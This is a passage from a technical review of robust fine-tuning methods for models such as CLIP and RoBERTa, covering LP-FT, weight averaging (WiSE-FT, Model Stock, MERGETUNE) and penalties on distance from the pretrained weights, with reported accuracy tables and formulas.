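The optimizer matters too. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* traces the weakness of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to the embedding layer, the first layer, which turns image patches into numbers. In many recent models, the gradients there are much larger than elsewhere at the start of fine-tuning. SGD applies one learning rate to all layers, so it changes the embedding layer too much, while AdamW avoids this by rescaling each step. Cutting the embedding layer's learning rate by a factor of five raised a CLIP model's average OOD accuracy from 67.9% to 75.0%, and freezing the layer raised it to 75.9%.

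The same study combined these fixes with LP-FT on five datasets:

| Second-stage optimizer | OOD accuracy without LP-FT (%) | With LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| SGD, embedding layer frozen | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| AdamW | 76.0 | 75.7 |

LP-FT gave a large gain with plain SGD, a small one once the embedding layer was frozen, and none with AdamW. A developer who already uses AdamW may therefore gain little from LP-FT on a model like this one.

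### How long to train the head

Ren and colleagues question whether the output layer should be trained to completion in the first stage. They measure the energy available to change the features as the average distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct labels. If the output layer fits the training data perfectly, this energy is zero, so the features cannot adapt even when adapting would help.

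They varied the length of the first stage and chose the length that performed best on validation data. All figures below are test accuracies (%) after the second stage.

| Pretraining and new task | No head training first | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels, then flower species | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with labels, then flower species | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
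| ImageNet with labels, then STL | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |

The second row shows that a long first stage can hurt. Features learned from ten classes of tiny images suit flowers badly, and training the head for 200 epochs first lowered the score by almost 17 points compared with skipping that stage.

The head can also learn from softened labels, which give the correct class 90% of the probability and spread the rest evenly. The second stage then returns to ordinary labels, so some energy remains however long the first stage lasts. For a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, softened labels raised validation accuracy on STL from 97.6% to 97.9%. They failed with the CIFAR-10 features on flowers, where the head never learned to fit the labels.

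In these experiments, Ren and colleagues measured accuracy on the new task's own distribution, not on distant OOD data. The extra feature movement that helps on the new task could reduce accuracy on distant OOD data, and that drop can't be detected with validation data from the fine-tuning task.

### Making the first stage harder

A head can fit the training data while relying on a shortcut. The second stage may then never correct this, because little gradient reaches the features for the more complex cue. Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed the first stage in three ways. Two add small perturbations to the features during head training, one to change the head's predictions as much as possible and the other to make the head as uncertain as possible. The third trains several sparse heads and averages them.

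On the dominoes images, the variants improved accuracy with random digits by at least two points over ordinary LP-FT. Results on real data depended on the task. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10's shifted sets rose from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%, compared with 87.5% for full fine-tuning. On DomainNet, accuracy changed by no more than about a quarter of a point. On Living-17, two variants made almost no difference, and the averaged heads lowered accuracy by a point. The features moved about as much as under ordinary LP-FT, so the gains on CIFAR-10 probably came from a better head rather than less distortion.

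### Text classifiers and oversized heads

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, identified another reason why LP-FT changes features less. They tested RoBERTa, a language model, with new classification heads on 13 text datasets. LP-FT outperformed full fine-tuning both ID and OOD.

Linear probing made the heads very large. On RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the norm (overall size) of the head's weights rose from 0.78 to 31.0, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.78. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the scores for correctly classified examples grow. Linear probing trains only the head, so all of that growth comes from the head's weights.

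The larger the head, the less the features need to change. If the features change by Δφ, the scores change by VΔφ, where V is the matrix of head weights. A head 40 times larger can therefore produce the same change in scores from a feature change one-fortieth the size. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before the second stage, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. This experiment is stronger evidence than their mathematical analysis, which approximates the model as linear in its parameters and covers only one pass through the data.

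Large heads can also make a model overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Trivedi and colleagues found that LP-FT ranked first for accuracy, but for calibration it ranked behind full fine-tuning on OOD data and behind linear probing on ID data. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning.

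Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number chosen on validation data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points. It never changes the model's top answer, so accuracy stays the same. Tomihari and Sato report this result for RTE's own test set, and a number chosen on ID data may not suit OOD data.

### Models that already have a good head

CLIP does not need a random head because its text network can build one from the category names. Kumar and colleagues suggested starting CLIP's fine-tuning from that head, as Wortsman and colleagues had already done. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compared seven fine-tuning methods in this setting but left out LP-FT. It fine-tuned the same CLIP network on ImageNet as Kumar and colleagues did and tested it on the same four shifted sets, so the results can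 be roughly compared.

| Method | Source | ImageNet (%) | Mean of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Morelli and colleagues | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Linear probing | Kumar and colleagues | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, random head | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 48.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, standard CLIP recipe | Morelli and colleagues | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| LP-FT | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | about 60.5 |
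| Weight interpolation | Morelli and colleagues | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Penalty on changes to image features | Morelli and colleagues | 82.9 | 64.6 |

Full fine-tuning with a random head scores 12 points below LP-FT. The standard CLIP recipe, which starts from the text-derived head, closes almost all of that gap. LP-FT's remaining lead is about one point, which differences in training settings could explain. The two best methods score about four points higher than LP-FT, which is not very surprising because Kumar and colleagues presented LP-FT as a simple remedy, not as the most accurate method available.

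CLIP's features change during fine-tuning even with a good starting head. Morelli and colleagues measured a CKA similarity of 0.40 between the features before and after standard fine-tuning. The text-derived head still misclassifies almost a third of ImageNet's test images, which in the terms of Ren and colleagues leaves plenty of energy to move the features. Training the head on ImageNet first would reduce that energy, but the new head would be less robust, as linear probing's lower score on the shifted sets shows.

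The text classifiers that Tomihari and Sato studied needed new output layers, but alignment training of a chat model usually keeps the pretrained output layer, so there is no randomly initialized one for LP-FT to replace. The features can still change, because the desired replies differ from the text the pretrained model would produce.

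## Why does averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights help?

Unlike LP-FT, which changes the fine-tuning procedure, weight interpolation combines the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the pretrained model after fine-tuning is finished. Wortsman and colleagues introduced the best-known version, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), in 2021. With CLIP, the averaged model often outperforms both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, even though averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless model.

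### The procedure

After ordinary fine-tuning, the developer sets each parameter of the averaged model to:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the pretrained parameters, θ₁ is the fine-tuned ones, and α sets the mix, from 0 (pretrained) to 1 (fine-tuned). If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.50, then α = 0.5 sets it to 0.40. The result is a single model of the original size, so it runs no slower, and trying another α takes no further training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when the developer has no domain knowledge.

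If fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Both models compute the same features g(x), so with heads W₀ and W₁ the averaged model's scores are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

Full fine-tuning breaks this equality. In the two-layer network f(x) = vᵀBx, averaging with α = 0.5 gives ¼(v₀ᵀB₀ + v₁ᵀB₁ + v₀ᵀB₁ + v₁ᵀB₀)x. The last two terms pass one model's features through the other model's head, which gives sensible answers only if the two sets of features are still compatible.

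### Results on ImageNet and its five shifts

Wortsman and colleagues averaged CLIP's weights with those of a copy they had fully fine-tuned on ImageNet, using values of α from 0 to 1. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test set | α = 0 (pretrained) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
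| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 68.6 |

At α = 0.5 the averaged model beat both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on all six test sets. Its mean on the shifted sets was 8.3 points above the fine-tuned model's and 3.6 above the pretrained model's.

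As α increases, accuracy rises and then falls. The shifted mean peaks at 77.4% near α = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% between 0.6 and 0.7. Choosing one of the two models with equal probability for each image would give about 81% on ImageNet and 71% on the shifted sets, more than five points below the averaged model on both. Even a small step back toward the pretrained model helps a lot. At α = 0.8, the shifted mean is back up to 73.3%, and ImageNet accuracy is 86.9%, higher than without averaging.

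Effective robustness declines as α increases, with no such peak. Measured against the ImageNet-V2 trend line, it is about +5.8 points at α = 0, +3.4 at 0.25, +1.8 at 0.5 and −0.1 at 1. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same gradual decline across many CLIP models. WiSE-FT therefore loses part of CLIP's advantage over the trend line but gains accuracy on both kinds of data.

The method also makes fine-tuning less sensitive to its settings. In one comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who sees only ImageNet results could not tell which run was the robust one. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights never produced a model better than those on the α curve. Among the alternatives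 they tried, only a running average of the weights during training reached it. (Distance penalties are related to interpolation, since *RoFt-Mol* (2025) shows that one such penalty amounts to using a different α for each direction in weight space.)

### Six further shifts

The team also tested six shifts unrelated to the five above, using α = 0.5. Most scores are accuracies, but the wildlife score is F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications.

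| Shifted data | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Averaged | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | +3.5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new locations | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | +6.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | +9.0 |
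| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | +23.2 |

Averaging lowered accuracy on the matching reference data by at most 0.3 points. The two largest gains were on the video sets, where the team trained only the head, so those results come from averaging outputs. Fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on these sets by 9 and 29 points, and averaging recovered most of the loss but did not reach the pretrained model's accuracy. On the other four sets, fine-tuning had already improved accuracy, and averaging improved it further.

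Averaging can also raise accuracy on test data from the fine-tuning distribution. Across seven datasets, including ImageNet, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned one by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

### Choosing α without OOD data

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment on other models. ALIGN and BASIC are image-text models similar to CLIP, and the last row is a classifier pretrained on 300 million labelled photographs.

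| Model | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, α = 0.5 | Shifted mean, pretrained | Shifted mean, fine-tuned | Shifted mean, α = 0.5 | Best α for shifted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 | 0.10–0.20 |
| CLIP, large | 86.2 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, smaller | 81.3 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 0.40 |
| BASIC-M | 86.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 0.45 |
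| ALIGN | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 0.45–0.55 |
| Photograph classifier | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 0.60–0.70 |

For CLIP, the default α is nearly ideal, since the best α would add only half a point to the mean score on shifted data. For BASIC-L, the default makes the averaged model slightly worse on shifted data than the pretrained one, while the best α would add 1.6 points. For ALIGN and the photograph classifier, the default loses about two points on ImageNet.

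The best α depends on how the pretrained and fine-tuned models compare on shifted data. It is lowest for BASIC-L, where the pretrained model led by almost eight points, and highest for the photograph classifier, where the pretrained model trailed by 4.5. A developer without OOD data cannot measure that gap, and choosing α by ID accuracy instead gives a value that is too high. For the larger CLIP model, the α with the best ImageNet accuracy gives a mean accuracy on shifted data 1.4 to 2.5 points below the peak, and for ALIGN 2.2 to 2.8 points below. In both cases the averaged model still beats the fine-tuned one.

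Some developers choose α on the same benchmarks they use for evaluation. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), a paper on fashion product search, tried ten values this way and argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That is reasonable, but the scores are still a best case for anyone who cannot test values of α on their users' data.

### When the pretrained model is weak

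Averaging helps only when the pretrained model is already useful for the task. *Interpreting CLIP* applied WiSE-FT to CLIP models trained on two much smaller collections of captioned images. Accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets rose steadily with α, the weight given to the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned model alone was more accurate than any average.

Results conflict on whether averaging helps with wildlife photographs. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that averaging at α = 0.5 improved every method it tried on DomainNet, where CLIP is strong, but hurt on the wildlife data, where CLIP is weak. Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points from averaging on the same wildlife dataset, even though their pretrained model scored only 15.5. Different CLIP models or training settings may explain the difference.

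The benefit also appears in newer systems when the starting model is strong. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a larger CLIP-style model on 200 bird species. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) raised accuracy on a separate bird collection from 71.6% to 82.3%, while accuracy on the training species barely changed, from 91.1% to 91.5%.

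### Why averaging two networks usually fails

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail when their hidden units are in a different order, even if both networks compute the same function. Suppose network A has two hidden units, the first reading x₁ and the second x₂, and outputs ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Network B is identical except that the two units are swapped. In their average, each unit reads (x₁ + x₂)/2 and each output weight is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the output is always zero.

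Real networks trained from separate random starts have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Wortsman and colleagues, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that averaging the weights of two such networks gives accuracy no better than chance.

Researchers measure the problem with the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition for two models A and B whose losses L are about equal:

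barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) − ½[L(Θ_A) + L(Θ_B)]

If the barrier is near zero, the loss stays low along the whole straight line between the models, a property called linear mode connectivity. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), it commonly appears when the models share an early part of their training, or when one network's units have been reordered to match the other's. In the example above, this reordering would make the two networks identical. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies this kind of matching to large, independently trained image and language models.

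Fine-tuned models need no matching because they share a starting point. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, whose work Wortsman and colleagues build on, fine-tuned the same model twice and found a straight path of low error between the two resulting models. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports the same for CLIP models fine-tuned on different small samples of images. On one satellite dataset, points on the line between two such models had a test loss 0.069 lower, on average, than the better of the two. WiSE-FT relies on a similar path between the pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy, and *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on one between two versions of a language model. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) finds that such paths are more likely in very large models but not guaranteed.

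There is also a simple case in which averaging weights must work. Suppose fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the output is a linear function of them, f(θ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀). Then

f((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) = f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁)

and averaging the weights again equals averaging the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues did see differences between the two in practice, so real fine-tuning only approximates this case.

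A low loss barrier between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights explains why the averaged model still works, but not why it beats both original models. If the loss were flat along the path between them, every point on it would do equally well.

### Complementary errors

One explanation is that the two models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues counted the images on which two models disagreed and one was right. This happened more often between the pretrained CLIP and a version with a retrained head than between two heads trained on separate halves of ImageNet.

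They also measured each model's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest score. The pretrained model had larger margins on shifted images, and the version with the retrained head had larger margins on ImageNet. When two models disagree, the one with the larger margin has more influence on the averaged scores. The average therefore tends to follow whichever model suits the image, without using any information about where the image came from.

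The best test of this explanation uses networks with no shared history. CLIP's outputs were averaged with those of EfficientNet-B6, an independently trained network of a different design. On the shifted sets, EfficientNet-B6 alone scored 62.3% and the pretrained CLIP model scored 73.3%. Their average scored 75.9%, though it was 0.3 points below EfficientNet-B6 on ImageNet. No straight path connects these two networks, so a large gain does not require one. The path matters because it lets a developer get the gain from one network instead of running two.

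### Diluting spurious cues

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan et al., 2023) reports that WiSE-FT correctly classifies a substantial share of the images that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models get wrong, which picking the better of their two answers could not do. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, that share was larger than WiSE-FT's entire gain over the better of the two models.

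They explain it with spurious cues, which match the label reliably only in the training data, as the digits do in the dominoes test. Suppose a classifier must tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training images, the dogs are black and indoors, the cows are spotted and on grass, and the camels are brown and on sand. One model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

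| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For example, the pretrained and fine-tuned models may mistake the same dog for two different animals. Averaging their weights weakens both errors but preserves the evidence for the dog, because that evidence comes from shape, which both models use.

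Lin and colleagues turned this into a theory. In its simplest case, each model uses two reliable cues and three spurious ones, and the models share no cues. Under the shift, each spurious cue takes a random value with probability p. Each model's accuracy is then 1 − p³/9, and the accuracy of their averaged outputs is 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729. At p = 0.9, the accuracies are 91.9% and 97.3%. One model gives a particular wrong answer when all three of its spurious cues point to it, but the averaged outputs give that answer only when at least five of the six spurious cues point to it.

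Results from an experiment with handwritten digits are consistent with the theory. Each image had 32 colored patches that matched the label in training but often did not in testing. Two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% under the mildest shift, and their averaged outputs scored 78.6%. With a single patch per image, both networks learned the same cue and averaging helped little.

The theory may also explain why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs. In a two-layer model, averaging the weights gives a cue that both models use four times the influence of a cue that only one uses, while averaging the outputs gives it twice the influence. The extra influence helps when the shared cues are the reliable ones. The link to CLIP is the weak point of the theory, because the evidence that CLIP and its fine-tuned copy use different cues comes mainly from heat maps of the image regions that influenced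 their answers.

Under both explanations, averaging should work poorly if one model's scores are much larger than the other's, since the average would then mostly follow that model. This happens on ImageNet-A, where the fine-tuned CLIP had an average confidence above 70% but was right only 37% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned with softened labels and blended training images, which keep confidence down, and then averaged as usual. Mean accuracy on the five shifted sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (81.7% to 81.6%). Dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging gave almost the same result, so the gain came mostly from balancing the two models rather than from a better fine-tuned model.

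### Flatness of the loss

Some researchers also suggest that averaging moves a model toward the center of a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. They expect models to generalize better in such regions.

*Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han) gives some support to the part about the center. They fine-tuned one CLIP model on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The fine-tuned models all lay at almost exactly the same distance from their average, and accuracy was higher closer to it. A single model scored 79.7% on ImageNet and 46.4% on the shifted sets, the average of two scored 80.2% and 47.8%, and the average of all 50 scored 80.6% and 48.9%. But this 2.5-point gain on shifted data is much smaller than the nine points that a similar CLIP model gained from averaging with its pretrained weights, so reaching the center of the fine-tuned models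 cannot be the main reason WiSE-FT works.

The evidence weighs against flatness as an explanation. Researchers measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by how much the loss rises when they change the weights slightly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that sharpness had little relation to ImageNet error among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with rank correlations between −0.21 and 0.20. On shifted data, the correlations were mostly negative, down to −0.67 on ImageNet-A, so flatter models tended to have higher error.

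*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) reached the same conclusion for nine fine-tuned CLIP models and then examined individual layers. For some of these models, no α beat the pretrained model's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Each of the failing models had at least one "straggler" layer with almost zero sharpness. Setting a random half of the weights in such layers to zero before averaging prevented the collapse in the two failing models tested.

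This may become a useful diagnostic, but the evidence is limited. Successful models also had such a layer at the α where their accuracy began to fall. The sharpness measurements used OOD images, so a developer without OOD data could not make them.

### Soups, Stock and MERGETUNE

Model soups extend the idea by averaging many models fine-tuned from the same starting weights with different settings, which requires many training runs. PAINT, by some of the WiSE-FT team, also extends it, using the WiSE-FT formula to improve a model on a task it does badly. It chooses α by accuracy on both that task and the tasks on which the model should keep its performance.

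Model Stock needs only two fine-tuned models, w₁ and w₂, plus the pretrained model w₀. For each layer it calculates the angle θ between the changes that the two runs made, and then sets

w = t(w₁ + w₂)/2 + (1 − t)w₀, with t = 2cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

If the two runs changed a layer in the same direction, cos θ is 1 and the formula keeps the whole change. If the changes are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the layer returns to its pretrained weights. The developer doesn't have to choose α. In tests by Jang and colleagues, Model Stock beat a soup of 48 models while using 1/24 as much training. With a large CLIP model, it scored 87.8% on ImageNet and 74.9% on the shifted sets, while WiSE-FT, with its own large CLIP model and the default α, scored 86.8% and 76.9%. If the two CLIP versions are comparable, Model Stock does better than WiSE-FT on ImageNet and worse on the shifted sets.

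*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) uses a single fine-tuned model and rescales the components of its weight changes. On a small CLIP model, this improved accuracy on both ImageNet and shifted test sets. Using the rescaled model in place of the fine-tuned model in WiSE-FT also gave better trade-offs between the two than ordinary WiSE-FT.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, argue that the pretrained and fine-tuned models can lie too far apart for averaging to work reliably. Their method trains further, looking for a model w with low-loss straight paths to both the pretrained model w₁ and the fine-tuned model w₂. It minimizes

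L₂(w) + λ‖w − w₁‖² + β · average over α of L₂(w₂ + α(w − w₂))

where L₂ is the loss on the fine-tuning task. The last term keeps the loss low on the path to the fine-tuned model. Checking the path to the pretrained model would require CLIP's pretraining data, which is not public. The middle term replaces that check with a penalty on distance, which assumes that the pretraining loss rises equally fast in every direction.

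| Method | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| Plain averaging | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| MERGETUNE | 82.3 | 62.3 |
| MERGETUNE, then averaging | 82.2 | 62.9 |

MERGETUNE's gain over plain averaging depends on the α used for the baseline. The baseline's scores almost match those that Wortsman and colleagues reported for the same CLIP network at α = 0.7, which are 82.6% on ImageNet and a shifted mean of 60.6%. A smaller α gives a better balance between the two. At MERGETUNE's level of ImageNet accuracy, their curve gives a shifted mean of about 62.2%, practically the same as MERGETUNE's. Averaging after MERGETUNE beats the curve by about half a point, a small gain for a second round of training.

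## Does penalizing distance from the pretrained model preserve its generalization?

Weight interpolation restores part of the pretrained model after fine-tuning, whereas proximity regularizers act during fine-tuning. They add a penalty or a limit that keeps the model near a reference model, usually the pretrained one, while it learns the new task. The methods differ mainly in whether they constrain the weights, the features or the outputs. In recent tests on CLIP, a penalty on the features kept much more accuracy on shifted data than a penalty on the weights. But closeness alone is not enough, because a model can match the pretrained one almost exactly in one respect and generalize no better.

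### Holding the weights close

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended a simple penalty called L2-SP, where "SP" stands for starting point. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, which pulls them toward zero. L2-SP pulls them toward their pretrained values θ₀ instead:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

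Here λ sets the strength of the pull. A new head has no pretrained values, so it gets ordinary weight decay.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network to recognize 120 breeds of dog. It scored 85.1% with L2-SP and 81.4% with weight decay. When they reattached the original head, the network had lost 4.7 points of ImageNet accuracy with L2-SP and 14.1 with weight decay. A variant of L2-SP that penalizes changes to each weight according to its importance for the pretraining data lost 4.2 points. The experiments did not test shifted versions of either task.

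### How far each direction moves

A quadratic loss shows what L2-SP does. Along one direction in weight space, let the task loss be (h/2)(θ − θ₁)². Full fine-tuning would end at θ₁, and the curvature h is how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. With L2-SP, the total is

(h/2)(θ − θ₁)² + (λ/2)(θ − θ₀)²

Setting the derivative h(θ − θ₁) + λ(θ − θ₀) to zero gives

θ = (hθ₁ + λθ₀)/(h + λ)

The weights therefore move a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way from θ₀ to θ₁. With λ = 1, they move 90% of the way along a direction with h = 9 and about 9% of the way along one with h = 0.1. Li and colleagues derived the same rule for a whole network with a quadratic loss.

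Weight interpolation moves the weights by the same fraction α of the fine-tuning change in every direction. Suppose there are only these two directions and full fine-tuning would move the weights by 1 along each. L2-SP moves the weights a distance of 0.90 and cuts the loss from 4.55 to 0.09. An interpolated model at the same distance has α = 0.64 and a loss of 0.59. L2-SP fits the task better at that distance because it moves the weights mainly in the direction that reduces the training loss most. This doesn't show that L2-SP does better on unfamiliar inputs, because h depends only on the fine-tuning data.

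The effect also depends on which weights the penalty covers. In the worked example of feature distortion, full fine-tuning from a zero head predicted 0.62 for the unseen input (0, 1), where the correct output was 1. If L2-SP covers only the features, training ends at the linear probing solution and the prediction is exactly 1. If a weak penalty also pulls the head toward its starting value of zero, the prediction is 0.57, worse than with no penalty. Similarly, Boursier and Flammarion report that L2-SP did well in their simulation only because they left some weights out of the penalty, which let the network add a new feature without increasing the penalty much.

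### Separate limits for separate layers

A single λ for a whole network is hard to choose. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that a large λ makes every layer underfit, while a small one constrains nothing enough. Projection methods give each layer its own limit γ on the distance from its pretrained weights. If an ordinary update takes a layer to θ̃, beyond the limit, the method scales the change back:

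θ = θ₀ + (γ/‖θ̃ − θ₀‖)(θ̃ − θ₀)

For instance, if a layer has moved 0.5 and its limit is 0.2, the projection shrinks the change to 40% of its original size. TPGM learns the limits from validation data. Its successor, FTP, learns them from the previous step's training data, and *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports a 35% speedup.

Tian and colleagues' own method, selective projection decay, restrains a layer only at certain steps. It compares the direction in which the task gradient would push the layer with the direction in which the layer has already moved. If the two conflict, the method pulls the layer back, by default to its distance before the step. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* is by the same three authors and two others, but it uses nearly the opposite trigger. It acts when the task gradient would push the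 layer further from the start, and then removes part of that push:

g = g₁ − ω(g₁·d/‖d‖²)d

In this rule, g₁ is the task gradient, d = θ − θ₀, and ω is a learned strength between 0 and 1. Both papers report gains over L2-SP. Since their rules trigger under opposite conditions, the gains may come from treating layers differently rather than from either rule, but only a direct comparison could settle that.

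The gains in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are modest. The directional projection study fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on DomainNet photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Average OOD accuracy was 34.5% for full fine-tuning, 36.2% for L2-SP, 36.9% for TPGM, 37.6% for FTP and 38.0% for directional projection. LP-FT, which has no distance penalty, scored 36.8%.

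### Randomly restoring pretrained weights

Mixout, which Cheolhyoung Lee and colleagues introduced in 2019, randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. At each step, the network runs with the weights

θ₀ + M ⊙ Δ/(1 − p)

where Δ is the learned change and M is a random mask that is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Suppose p = 0.8, a pretrained weight is 0.30, and its learned change is +0.05. The network uses 0.30 on four steps out of five and 0.55 on the fifth, which averages 0.35, the value it uses after training. A large change makes the network's behavior jump between steps, so training favors small ones.

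*Revisiting Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes Mixout as an L2 penalty that strengthens as p rises. On a quadratic loss, it acts more like interpolation. Suppose each weight has its own curvature h, and let D = θ₁ − θ₀ be the distance from its pretrained value θ₀ to the loss minimum θ₁. If the weight moves by Δ on average, the expected loss is (h/2)[(Δ − D)² + Δ²p/(1 − p)]. This is smallest at Δ = (1 − p)D, so every weight moves the same fraction of the way to its minimum, whatever its curvature.

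Real networks do not follow this picture closely. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on one DomainNet style and tested it on three others. Mixout raised average OOD accuracy to 67.3%, from 61.5% for full fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, Mixout lowered average accuracy on four shifted test sets from 56.5% to 54.4%. The pretrained model scored higher than Mixout in both cases, at 70.1% and 59.1%.

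Their revised version, GMixout, keeps each mask for many steps and replaces the fixed θ₀ with a running average of the weights during training. It scored 72.3% on DomainNet and 60.7% on the ImageNet shifts, above the pretrained model on both. A simpler method that trains only a random tenth of the weights, chosen once, scored 69.4% and 60.5%, so GMixout's added complexity helped very little on the ImageNet shifts.

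### Holding the features close

Distance between weights is an indirect measure of distance between models. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but no output, for example. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore proposed LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the features:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_θ(xᵢ) − Φ_θ₀(xᵢ)‖²

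The sum runs over the N fine-tuning inputs, and Φ joins the features from several layers into one list.

Forgetting was measured by training new linear classifiers on the features before and after fine-tuning, using datasets unrelated to the fine-tuning task, and comparing their accuracy. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for a CLIP model whose fine-tuning started from its text-derived head.

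| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | −11.1 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −8.8 | −2.9 | +1.8 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −5.7 | −2.6 | +0.9 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

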